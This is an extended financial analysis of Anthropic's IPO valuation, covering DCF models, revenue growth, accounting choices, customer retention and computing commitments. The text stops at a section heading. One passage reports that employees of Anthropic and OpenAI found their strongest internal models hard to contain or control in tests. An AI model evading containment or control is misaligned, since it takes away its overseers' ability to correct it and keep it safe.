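Damodaran values a company by choosing a story about it and turning each part of the story into a number. He thought Anthropic's value depended mainly on how large the market for AI products and services becomes and how much of it the company wins. In the story he considered most likely, Anthropic's revenue approaches $1 trillion within ten years. His estimates of 2036 revenue range from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best. *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 金融界, listed the main inputs to his valuation.

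| Input | Assumption | What it implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue in 2036 | about $1 trillion | growth of about 35% a year from $50 billion in 2026 |
| Operating margin | 27.5% | $275 billion of operating profit before tax in 2036 |
| Sales-to-capital ratio | 3 to 1 | $1 of investment for every $3 of added revenue, or about $317 billion over ten years |
| Cost of capital | 9.74% | $1 of cash in 2036 is worth about 39 cents at the end of 2026 |
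| Value of Anthropic | $1.48 trillion | |

The revenue assumption matters most, and it is very large. On 9 November, Damodaran (2026) estimated in *The AI Trade Deconstructed* that the current revenue of all AI products and services was about $250 billion, even counting the run rates that companies had leaked. In his story, Anthropic alone therefore reaches four times the current revenue of the whole industry. He compared the exercise to reading a kindergarten pupil's report card, possibly that of a gifted child, to decide how much to put into the college fund.

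A simple reconstruction, not Damodaran's own spreadsheet, shows how these inputs lead to about $1.5 trillion. It assumes that revenue grows from $50 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2036 in fairly even yearly steps, the margin rises to 27.5% by 2032, tax is a quarter of profit, and everything grows by 3% a year after 2036. Profit after tax in 2036 is $206 billion, and the company is worth about $3.0 trillion at the end of that year, or $1.19 trillion discounted to 2026. The cash from 2027 to 2036 adds $0.33 trillion, for a total of $1.52 trillion before counting the cash Anthropic already holds. Nearly four fifths of the value comes from the years after 2036.

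The model also makes it possible to change one input at a time:

| Change | Resulting value |
| --- | --- |
| None | $1.5 trillion |
| Revenue of $1.5 trillion in 2036 | $2.3 trillion |
| Revenue of $200 billion in 2036 | $0.3 trillion |
| Operating margin of 20% | $1.0 trillion |
| Cost of capital of 12% | $1.0 trillion |
| $1 of investment for every $1 of added revenue | $1.0 trillion |
| Growth of 3.5% a year after 2036 | $1.6 trillion |

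A fairly modest shortfall in the margin cuts the value by a third, and the value varies nearly sevenfold across the range of revenue that Damodaran considered possible.

A valuation like this assumes the company survives, so an analyst may reduce it to account for the chance of failure. A 10% chance that shareholders lose everything would reduce $1.48 trillion to $1.33 trillion. Historically, roughly one in 10 to 20 companies rated around BB+ has defaulted within ten years. Anthropic's large cash balance makes an early default less likely than it was for those companies, and its commitments to buy computing make a later one more likely.

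Damodaran was harsher about shareholders' rights than about the price. He wrote that the founders' 50.1% of the vote cancels out any influence public shareholders might have, and that the public benefit structure gives the company legal permission to do almost anything with their money. He joked that the voting design would make Kim Jong Un feel outdone. None of the inputs above measures the effect of these weak rights. Investors who share his objection have reason to pay less than the cash flows alone suggest, because they could not remove managers who spent the money badly.

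### From $1.48 trillion to a price per share

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s June Share Price Supports an Implied Value Near $998 Billion* (2026) gave a fully diluted count of about 16.94 billion shares before the offering. Damodaran's value of $1.48 trillion is about $87 a share on that count, or about $82 on the 18.07 billion shares implied by the $1.5 trillion value at the offer price. The lower figure is right if his value already includes the money from the offering. Three weeks before Anthropic set its price, he had come within about 5% of it using a method that did not start from what other investors were willing to pay.

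The count of 16.94 billion shares also makes the $1.5 trillion figure more credible. Adding the 1.4 billion new shares gives 18.4 billion, close to the share count that $1.5 trillion implies. FutureSearch noted that press coverage had put the fully diluted value at up to $1.4 trillion at the top of the original price range. At $78 a share, that implies 17.9 billion shares.

| Date | Share price | Fully diluted value | Compared with $1.48 trillion |
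| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $1.50 trillion | 1% higher |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.76 trillion | 19% higher |
| 24 November, close | $81.92 | $1.48 trillion | equal |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | $2.19 trillion | 48% higher |

His valuation therefore supports the offer price much better than the early December price. In the simple model, with the other inputs unchanged, revenue would have to reach about $1.45 trillion in 2036, almost his best case, to justify $121.04 a share. An investor who learned in November that Anthropic was growing faster than expected could reasonably raise the forecast. But only very good news about the 2030s would justify a 48% rise in the nine days from the low of 24 November.

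The closeness of Damodaran's $1.48 trillion valuation to the offer price is less impressive than it looks. When he wrote, Anthropic's shares were already trading privately at valuations of about $1.4 trillion, and a modeler can check whether a result looks sensible before publishing it. With inputs this uncertain, he could have defended a value of $1.0 trillion or $2.0 trillion just as easily.

### Why New Constructs arrived at a tenth of the value

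The lowest value in New Constructs' *Anthropic Is The Most Ridiculous IPO of 2026* (2026) was $144 billion, about a tenth of Damodaran's. New Constructs and Damodaran disagree less about the business than that gap suggests.

New Constructs' 20% margin is after tax and Damodaran's 27.5% is before tax, so the two are almost the same: at a 25% tax rate, his is 20.6% after tax. His cost of capital is slightly higher than New Constructs' 9.33%, and that alone would make his valuation of Anthropic lower. The big differences are the $518 billion that New Constructs subtracted for computing contracts and the lower revenue in its low scenario. If revenue in that scenario grew 20% for one more year, it would reach about $530 billion in 2036, roughly half of what Damodaran expects.

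| Step | Change | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New Constructs' low scenario | | $144 billion |
| Leave out the deduction for computing contracts | +$518 billion | $662 billion |
| Raise revenue in 2036 from $530 billion to $1 trillion | about +$590 billion | about $1.25 trillion |
| All other differences | about +$230 billion | $1.48 trillion |

The third step assumes that value rises in proportion to revenue, so the split is approximate. Even so, the deduction and the revenue forecast account for more than four fifths of the gap. The other differences probably include a margin that improves faster and a higher value for the years after the forecast.

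New Constructs' middle scenario projects that Anthropic will take in $1.2 trillion in 2035, more than Damodaran expects in 2036, with nearly the same margin. Yet it values the company at $1.1 trillion, below his $1.48 trillion. Without the deduction, its valuation would be $1.62 trillion.

Whether to subtract the contracts is therefore their most important disagreement. Damodaran noted that Anthropic's accounts show little investment in computing so far, but that it has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it. He counted those commitments among the risks and used the sales-to-capital ratio to estimate the cost of growth. The 3 to 1 ratio is generous for a company that needs so many chips and data centres. At 1 to 1, the simple model's valuation falls by about $0.5 trillion, almost the same as New Constructs' deduction. But a company that invested that heavily in its own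 data centres would pay less rent, so its margin should be higher than 27.5%. The 3 to 1 ratio makes sense if Anthropic keeps renting and the margin already accounts for the rent.

They also disagree about whether Anthropic can reach a 20% margin. New Constructs cited an index of what customers pay for language-model tokens, which fell from $2.04 in late May to $0.97 at the end of August. When prices halve in three months, a seller's costs have to fall as fast to maintain its margin. Damodaran relied on the company's accounts, which show computing costs falling from more than 250% of revenue to 48%.

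A third estimate helps show how widely such assumptions can vary. In August, the trading platform Webull quoted Chan Ahn's calculation that a $2 trillion valuation would require revenue of roughly $725 billion by 2036. New Constructs, answering nearly the same question, put the required revenue at $3.6 trillion.

| | New Constructs | Damodaran's inputs | Ahn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue needed for $2 trillion | $3.6 trillion in 2035 | about $1.3 trillion in 2036 | $725 billion in 2036 |
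| Margin | 10% after tax | about 21% after tax | 25% of revenue as free cash |
| Yearly return | 9.33% | 9.74% | 10% |
| Value at the end, as a multiple of that year's profit or cash | 12 to 13 | about 15 | 25 |
| Deduction for computing contracts | $518 billion | none | none |

The required returns are nearly identical, so the answers differ fivefold mainly because of the margin, the final multiple and the deduction. Ahn's estimate is the most favourable to Anthropic, largely because it assumes that investors in 2036 will pay 25 times the company's free cash flow. That multiple is based on what investors pay for good companies now, so what looks like a valuation depends partly on current market pricing. When Ahn raised the required return to 13%, the revenue needed rose to about $950 billion.

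### The objection to every such model

Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, thinks none of these calculations should persuade anyone. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, wrote on 11 November that he too had a valuation, of under $1 billion, and no model to support it. He objected that "the inputs usually matter far more than the mathematics". He accepts cash-flow forecasts for a mature electricity company and in private equity, where a buyer commits to a business plan, a holding period and a target return, and can later compare the result with the plan. But he doubts that anyone can forecast a business whose main product is only a few years old.

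He is right about the inputs, as the sevenfold range from Damodaran's own revenue figures confirms, but his example is less accurate. He joked that the difference between a value of $1 trillion and one of $1.5 trillion probably depends on whether the analyst chose long-run growth of 3% or 3.5%. In the simple model, that change adds only 6%. A difference of half a trillion dollars comes from forecasts of the business's revenue, margins or investment, and new evidence about those arrives every quarter.

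An investor also cannot avoid the problem by declining to forecast, because anyone who buys at $83, or refuses to, has made a judgement about future profits. A model at least lets others examine and criticise that judgement. Damodaran invited readers to disagree and choose their own path for the company. Phalippou's objection is still a strong reason to doubt the precision of the $1.48 trillion figure, and not to call the shares overpriced merely because they trade 10% or 20% above it.

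A good valuation can also be useless for timing trades. Damodaran bought Nvidia shares in 2018, before the AI boom, because he thought they were undervalued. He sold them in four instalments as the price rose above his estimates of their value, finishing in 2026, and admits that he gave up money by selling early.

### A yardstick for the companies still private

Khan (2026), in the research firm Morningstar's *Chasing New Frontiers*, saw Anthropic as well placed to capture value as AI spreads. Davis (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO to Cast Long Shadow Over Private AI Stocks*, a PitchBook article republished by its owner Morningstar, was more concerned with how the listing would affect other AI companies. Davis reported bids valuing Anthropic at up to $2.0 trillion, which later settled between $1.5 trillion and $1.8 trillion. Few trades went through, because the company restricted transfers. Investors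 in private companies negotiate prices with little public information, but once Anthropic listed, anyone could see its share price change by the minute and read its results every quarter.

Davis expects investors to judge OpenAI, Mistral, Cohere and other private developers against Anthropic from now on, which in Damodaran's terms is pricing. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth 19 times its October run rate. The same multiple would value a private developer with a run rate of $2 billion at $38 billion. By 3 December Anthropic's multiple was 27, which would value the smaller company at $54 billion, although nothing about its business had changed. A public benchmark makes private valuations more consistent with each other, but it makes them more accurate only if the benchmark is right. If investors are overpaying for Anthropic, they will now overpay for its rivals as well.

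Harrison Rolfes, a senior analyst at PitchBook, expects investors either to lower their expectations for the next group of developers or to decide that Anthropic's valuation "assumed too much". He pointed to the company's commitments of at least $855 billion for computing and infrastructure, most of it under fixed or minimum terms. Few rivals could match that spending. The rise in Anthropic's shares by early December suggests a third outcome, at least for a while, in which its price raises the valuations of other developers.

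The yardstick will also change often, because Anthropic releases a major model about twice a year and Davis expects its shares to react to each release and to those of its rivals. A private developer that needs money just after a disappointing Claude model could get a worse price for reasons unrelated to its own work.

Damodaran expects investors to distinguish more carefully between AI companies over time. After technology shares fell sharply in early November, he divided the companies into suppliers, which sell chips and equipment; builders, which own the data centres; and product companies such as Anthropic, which rent them. Investors had been raising and lowering their valuations of all three groups together, but the groups' interests are starting to diverge, and he thought investors might be learning to treat them differently.

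The accounting helps explain why the boom has looked so profitable so far. If a cloud company spends $50 billion on chips that last five years and cost $20 billion to produce, the chip maker reports a $30 billion profit at once, while the cloud company spreads its cost over five years and deducts only $10 billion in the first. Together they report $20 billion of extra profit that year, before anyone has paid to use the chips. Damodaran argued that this effect had raised American companies' total earnings and supported share prices while interest rates climbed. If the purchases stopped, the $30 billion profit would disappear but the $10 billion yearly deduction would continue. Chip makers and cloud companies can both stay profitable only if the customers of companies like Anthropic spend far more than the roughly $250 billion a year they spend now.

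## Whether the revenue will last and turn into profit

Anthropic took in $41 million in 2023. Revenue rose to $386 million the next year and to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion, fourteen times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier. Any defence of the share price assumes that most customers will keep paying and that a good part of what they pay will eventually be profit.

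Sacra's *Anthropic* gives recent quarterly revenue from the amended prospectus. The table also shows spending on computing and infrastructure. The cost figures from before the second quarter of 2026 are approximate because most come from subtracting one published total from another.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the quarter before | Revenue added | Computing as a share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
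| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | | | over 250% |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | 109% | $0.4 billion | about 175% |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% | $0.6 billion | about 150% |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% | $0.7 billion | about 145% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | $2.7 billion | about 72% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | $6.8 billion | 48% |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | $5.4 billion | 58% |

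One slow quarter is weak evidence of a lasting change. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that growth fell from 144% to 47%, and *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) noted that it was the first quarter to add less revenue than the one before. But growth had also slowed to 48% at the end of 2025, and it jumped to 132% in the following quarter.

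Damodaran gave three reasons for the slowdown: OpenAI had gained market share, some companies had moved to cheaper open models, and Anthropic had run short of computing capacity. The shortage is the least worrying, because Anthropic can recover the lost sales when it gets more chips. Anthropic also paid extra to rent chips at short notice, which supports the shortage explanation, since a company with idle chips would not do that.

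October was better, with a run rate of $81 billion, or about $6.75 billion of sales in the month. Even with no growth in November and December, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $20 billion, 19% above the third quarter's. For revenue to rise by another $5.4 billion from the third quarter to the fourth, monthly sales would need to grow by about 10% in both November and December.

### Reconciling the losses

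Anthropic's reported losses grew alongside its sales. It lost $42 billion in 2025, nine times its revenue. About $34 billion of that was an accounting charge, according to Reuters' account of the draft prospectus, as relayed in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). The same kind of charge explains most of the losses since.

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
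| Revenue | $4.6 billion | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $12.7 billion | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.1 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Non-cash charge on convertible notes and similar financing | about $34 billion | $72.4 billion | $21.9 billion |
| Other items, net | close to zero | $7.7 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Net loss | $42.0 billion | $80.7 billion | $23.3 billion |

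If a $1 billion convertible note becomes worth $5 billion in shares, the company records a $4 billion loss, although it has spent no cash. These losses grow when investors become more optimistic about the company, and they end when the notes convert into shares.

Existing shareholders do lose value, because the lender gets a larger share of the company than $1 billion would now buy. But a fully diluted share count that includes the notes already accounts for this loss. An investor who values Anthropic on that count would count the loss twice by also treating the net loss as money the business burned.

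The $7.7 billion of other items in the first half also consists largely of non-cash charges. In *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, Franzen (2026) found $8.72 billion of non-cash charges on other financial instruments in the cash-flow statement. About $1 billion of income, probably interest on Anthropic's cash, would account for the difference. These items explain why Damodaran arrived at a first-half operating loss of more than $8 billion, while Anthropic reported one of $693 million. He removed the $72 billion charge from the net loss but left the other items in.

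Anthropic's cash flow was more favourable than either kind of loss. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more than they spent in the first nine months of 2026, after using up $2 billion in the same months of 2025. Some of the surplus comes from timing, since customers may pay before Anthropic's own bills fall due, and some comes from paying staff in shares rather than cash. The surplus is still good evidence that Anthropic did not rely on investors' money to run its operations in 2026.

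### The third-quarter profit and what it leaves out

Anthropic made a profit in the third quarter only on what it calls an adjusted basis. Nolan put its adjusted operating margin at 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter, which implies a profit of about $2.5 billion. Without the adjustments, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million. The $3.1 billion difference is stock-based pay and charitable contributions that did not use cash, including a $2.0 billion charge for a programme that matches employees' donations.

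The $2.0 billion charge for donations may not recur at that size, so a forecast can reasonably exclude it. Stock-based pay will recur every quarter, and excluding it overstates profit because Anthropic would have to pay its engineers more cash to keep them if it stopped giving them shares. Excluding only the donation charge gives an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, the same margin as in the second quarter. Smaller donation charges may have reduced that quarter's profit too, so the margin before donations probably fell slightly.

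Anthropic also blamed the loss on the $5.0 billion of short-term computing, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It didn't say how much more. If the premium was 50%, the same capacity would have cost about $3.3 billion under multi-year contracts, and saving $1.7 billion would have turned the loss into a profit. But Anthropic needed that capacity to serve its customers, so it had to pay the premium to grow that fast.

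The increase in computing costs is more troubling. For every extra dollar of revenue, these costs rose by 32 cents between the first and second quarters and by 80 cents between the second and third.

Anthropic's computing costs fell quickly, from over 250% of revenue to 48%. The company attributes the improvement to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). A half-empty hotel can double its guests without adding a room, so its costs per guest fall steeply, but once it is full, it has to pay for new rooms. Much of Anthropic's fall in costs seems to have come from filling capacity like this. Further falls will have to come from cheaper chips, more efficient models or better contracts.

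Knowing how much of Anthropic's computing serves paying customers and how much trains new models would help settle whether existing sales are profitable, but the published figures conflict. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives $2.4 billion for serving customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion for research. These add up to $12.1 billion, which is more than the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on all computing and infrastructure in those months.

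### Counting sales through Amazon and Google in full

Many companies buy Claude through a cloud platform they already use. If a customer spends $100 on Claude through Amazon and Amazon keeps $16, Anthropic uses gross accounting and records $100 of revenue and a $16 marketing cost. Under net accounting, it would record $84 of revenue and no cost for Amazon's share. The profit is the same, but gross accounting makes the company look larger.

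Under accounting rules, a company can count the full value of sales made through partners only if it is the one selling to the customer. Anthropic argues that it is the seller, or "principal", because it sets the price and delivers the service. OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through partners such as Microsoft, and has told investors and employees that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars. Damodaran told Bloomberg that either method is acceptable if a company uses it consistently, according to Wallstreetcn's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* (2026).

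Reporting revenue on a gross rather than net basis had a modest effect in 2025. Amazon and Google handled about $2.16 billion of Anthropic's sales that year, 47% of the total, up from 11% in 2023, and received about $351 million for it. 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* relays these figures from Reuters, which calculated that the platforms kept 16 cents of each dollar. On a net basis, Anthropic's revenue would have been 8% lower.

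By 2026 the effect had more than doubled. *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Anthropic's fees to channel partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year, from almost nothing a year earlier. That increase equals 17% of revenue. At 16 cents per dollar of sales, $2.7 billion would require $16.9 billion of sales through partners, which is more than Anthropic's entire revenue for those months. Either the platforms now keep much more than 16 cents, or the $2.7 billion includes payments to other kinds of partners.

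If partners still took 17%, Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion would be about $67 billion on a net basis. OpenAI's net figure at the time was about $50 billion, so Anthropic's lead would be about $17 billion rather than $31 billion. This conversion is rough, and investors who tried to compare the two companies on the same basis concluded that they lacked the information to do it accurately.

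Partner fees also limit how profitable Anthropic can become. In the first half, Anthropic spent 55 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, 19 on staff, 19 on sales, marketing and partners, and about 10 on everything else, leaving a loss of 4 cents. Damodaran's valuation of $1.48 trillion assumes an operating margin of 27.5%. If partners keep taking 17 cents, that leaves 55.5 cents for all other costs, but Anthropic spent 58 on computing alone in the third quarter. Even if staff and the remaining costs fell to half their present share of revenue, as they might in a much larger company, computing would have to fall to about 40 cents. That is plausible for the 2030s, given that computing fell to 48 cents in the second quarter, but nothing in Anthropic's accounts so far shows that it can get there.

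### Customers who can leave at short notice

Anthropic has far more large customers than it did a year ago. By the end of September, more than 11,900 had spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 of them had spent at least $10 million, according to Rijo. Customers who spent at least $100,000 supplied 74% of revenue. The other 26% came from about 40 million smaller customers, who paid about $230 each on average.

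The prospectus also gives a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. PitchBook's June estimate of 140% to 170% was much too low, and the 500% that Rao quoted in May no longer looks exaggerated. If the 900% applies to third-quarter sales, customers who were already paying in the third quarter of 2025 supplied about $12.4 billion of the $17.0 billion.

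But a retention rate measured while customers were still discovering uses for Claude may not predict what they will do when a finance department sets a limit. Usage fees supplied 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Kahn points out that many contracts let customers reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reported in mid-2026 that some organisations had already pulled back because of usage costs.

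Anthropic is trying to secure more of its sales in advance by offering lower prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. Contracted revenue that it had yet to earn rose from $10.8 billion in June to $13.8 billion in September. The September figure equals less than eleven weeks of sales at the third quarter's pace, while many of Anthropic's contracts for computing run for years.

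The five largest customers supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months but only 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half. If their share was also 29% in the second quarter, their spending rose from about $3.4 billion that quarter to $3.6 billion in the third, while everyone else's rose by more than 60%. Depending less on a few buyers makes a company safer, but the drop is less reassuring if it happened because the biggest buyers, who have the most reason to look for savings, had nearly stopped increasing their spending. The five largest may also have been different companies in each period, in which case the calculation means little.

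According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its nine-month revenue, roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms. Anthropic would lose some of that money if it enforced those rules strictly.

### Cheaper models and customers who switch

New Constructs and Baker argue that Anthropic will lose customers to cheap open-weight models or have to cut its prices. By late 2026, there was better evidence on this question than the price of DeepSeek R1.

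Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, sales would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. The loss is surprisingly small, given that average token prices halved over the summer, according to the index that New Constructs cited. The $600 million figure may understate the pressure on revenue, because it might not include customers who paid less by switching to a cheaper Claude model.

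Anthropic already sells models at the low prices that are supposed to threaten it. The table shows the cost of a job with one million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens, using Sacra's list of prices and the July price of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
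| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $8 |
| Kimi K3 | $3 | $15 | $6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $4 |

Only the top model costs several times as much as Kimi K3. The comparison is imperfect because models differ in how many tokens they need for the same job and how often they fail at it. Independent hosts can also charge different prices for open-weight models. The American company Fireworks runs Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and keeps no customer data, which removes one common objection to using a Chinese model.

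The best closed models were still the most capable. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). But on 4 November Moonshot published the parameters of a successor to Kimi K3, less than four months after K3 came out. Anthropic therefore has a limited time to charge a high price for each new Claude model before a cheaper model can do the same work. Its revenue will last if its newer models keep becoming able to do work that cheaper models can't, at least as fast as the older work becomes cheap.

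Some customers have already moved. Cursor, a popular coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to *Forbes* reporting cited by Sacra. Spellbook's case weakens Anthropic's argument that customers won't abandon Claude once they have built it into their work. It also shows that software companies have less reason to keep buying Claude when Anthropic starts selling to their customers.

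Aggregate figures are better evidence than two examples from 11,900 large customers. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in *Fortune*'s *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Anthropic's run rate rose by 14% in October alone. If overall demand for AI had stalled, both companies should have slowed, so it is more likely that business moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Such a shift would be good news about Anthropic's autumn, but it makes the company's revenue look less secure. OpenAI was the one gaining in the third quarter, and companies that use both can move work back as soon as OpenAI has the better model.

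### What the customers get for their money

Customers can keep increasing their spending for years only if they gain from it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, a share that had not grown. Spending on Claude multiplied over the same period, so buyers had probably not yet seen measurable profit from much of it.

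That survey is the best evidence that some of the revenue is experimental and could disappear in a bad year. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic than about AI in general, because it counts companies equally whether they spend a few thousand dollars or $10 million. Three quarters of Anthropic's sales come from customers that have raised their spending well above the trial stage, and these may be the companies that benefit from AI.

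Demand can also last when the businesses using Claude see no rise in profit. Suppose every software company uses Claude to write code at lower cost, and competition forces them all to pass the saving on to their customers. None of them reports a higher profit, but any company that cancelled its subscription would have higher costs than its rivals. Businesses keep paying for email and spreadsheets for much the same reason.

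Individual success stories add little evidence. PwC, for example, reported cutting an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days, but it also sells its clients projects that use Claude.

### Models that are too risky to sell

Rao's case for lasting growth depends on each new model doing work that the previous one couldn't. Safety problems could interrupt the release of new models even if the research goes well. On 24 November, the day the shares closed below the offer price, Axios published *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). It reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests.

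Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training such models. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Anthropic had already warned investors in its amended prospectus of 2 November that it might "imminently" reach a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards its models require. The threshold concerns AI dramatically speeding up AI research. In its next amendment, on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

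Withholding a model would hurt Anthropic's sales. The company would have paid to train a model it couldn't charge for, and the models it does sell would lose their advantage as rivals caught up. If OpenAI also held back, Anthropic would not lose ground to its main competitor, but developers of open-weight models would have time to catch up with both companies.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model fell short in safety tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). The replacement came out in mid-November, and OpenAI's revenue run rate was flat until the end of that month. The delay may have contributed, but so may customers moving to Claude for other reasons.

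Anthropic's sales would have to grow by about 6% a month after October 2026 to reach Goldman's forecast of $136 billion for 2027. If growth stopped for the first three months and then resumed at the same rate, revenue in every month of 2027 would be 16% lower, and the year's total would be about $114 billion.

Anthropic could also release a model only to selected customers. It sells Mythos 5.1, which uses the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, only through restricted programmes for work such as cybersecurity and life sciences. Vetted customers like these could pay for a model that the public can't use, but they would have to pay a great deal to replace sales to everyone else. Anthropic is counting on those sales to pay for the computing it has already ordered, and it would owe most of that money whether or not it released the model.

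## Whether the computing commitments can be paid for

Anthropic rents most of its computing and orders much of it years before it knows what customers will buy. By 10 November 2026 its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, came to $900.9 billion, eleven times its October run rate. If sales fall, a company that owes this much may go bankrupt, while one with few obligations can shrink.

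### From $518 billion to $901 billion

The $518 billion that New Constructs deducted comes from the draft prospectus that leaked in September. It covers six suppliers over about ten years, and KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* has the breakdown. The table compares this total with later figures, mainly from Zinner and from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026).

| Supplier | September draft | Latest figure | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave |
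| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $111.1 billion | $121.3 billion | July 2033 | after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | $110.0 billion | April 2036 | after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | $47.2 billion | June 2033 | after a serious breach by Microsoft |
| Broadcom (leased equipment) | $161.2 billion | $125.2 billion under its 2026 lease | five years | after a default |
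| SpaceX | up to $84.5 billion | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| AMD | over $20 billion | no newer figure | | if certain conditions fail |

Anthropic told investors in the draft that about 80% of the $518 billion was non-cancelable or due regardless of use. The first four rows add up to that share. The Google, Amazon and Microsoft figures are minimums. If Anthropic uses $10 billion of Google's capacity in a period with a $15 billion minimum, it generally still owes $15 billion. However, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) points out that the money is due only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so late delivery also delays the bills.

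When the prospectus became public on 26 October, the totals in its table of commitments were blank, so reporters had to add up the contracts. In *Fortune* that day, Forlini (2026) reported planned computing spending of up to $567 billion, while Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. A week later Anthropic filled in a total of $895.4 billion, which it raised to $900.9 billion on 10 November. That total includes smaller suppliers, such as the chip-rental companies Nscale and Lambda, and leases on sites that have not opened yet.

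About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is less certain, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), because it comes from contracts that Anthropic or the supplier can end, or that depend on conditions such as the supplier finding financing, a site or permits. That leaves about $682 billion of firm commitments, compared with $414 billion in the draft. Anthropic therefore cannot easily avoid paying most of the increase, although some of the increase may come from older contracts that the six-supplier total left out.

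Beyond the $900.9 billion, Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements without a fixed value, apparently for capacity on Google's own chips between 2028 and 2031. It also keeps signing and enlarging contracts. In May 2026, it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for three years, or roughly $45 billion, according to SpaceX's prospectus as quoted in Willison (2026). By October, the maximum payment to SpaceX had grown to $120.5 billion.

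### When the money is due

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the timing. The yearly averages follow from it.

| Period | Due | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

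Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, an annual rate of $39 billion, and that bill is set to rise by about 80% almost immediately. The last average understates the annual payments in the early 2030s, because the largest cloud contracts end between 2033 and 2036 and payments will probably be concentrated before then.

The SpaceX contracts give Anthropic the most freedom. At full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December, they cost about $3.1 billion a month. Either side can give 90 days' notice to end one agreement from January 2027 and the other from March. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, expects Anthropic to drop this capacity first because it costs more than long-term capacity. But SpaceX can also end the agreements, possibly before Anthropic has replacement capacity. Nearly all the payments for the conditional capacity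 fall after September 2027.

The $70.7 billion may also understate the first year's bill. Cape Fear's breakdown of the slightly lower 2 November figure leaves about $20 billion that is neither long-term nor conditional, which is close to what Anthropic would pay SpaceX if it gave notice at the first opportunity. If Anthropic counted only those SpaceX payments, keeping the capacity until September 2027 would cost roughly $15 billion more.

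### One case with growth and one without

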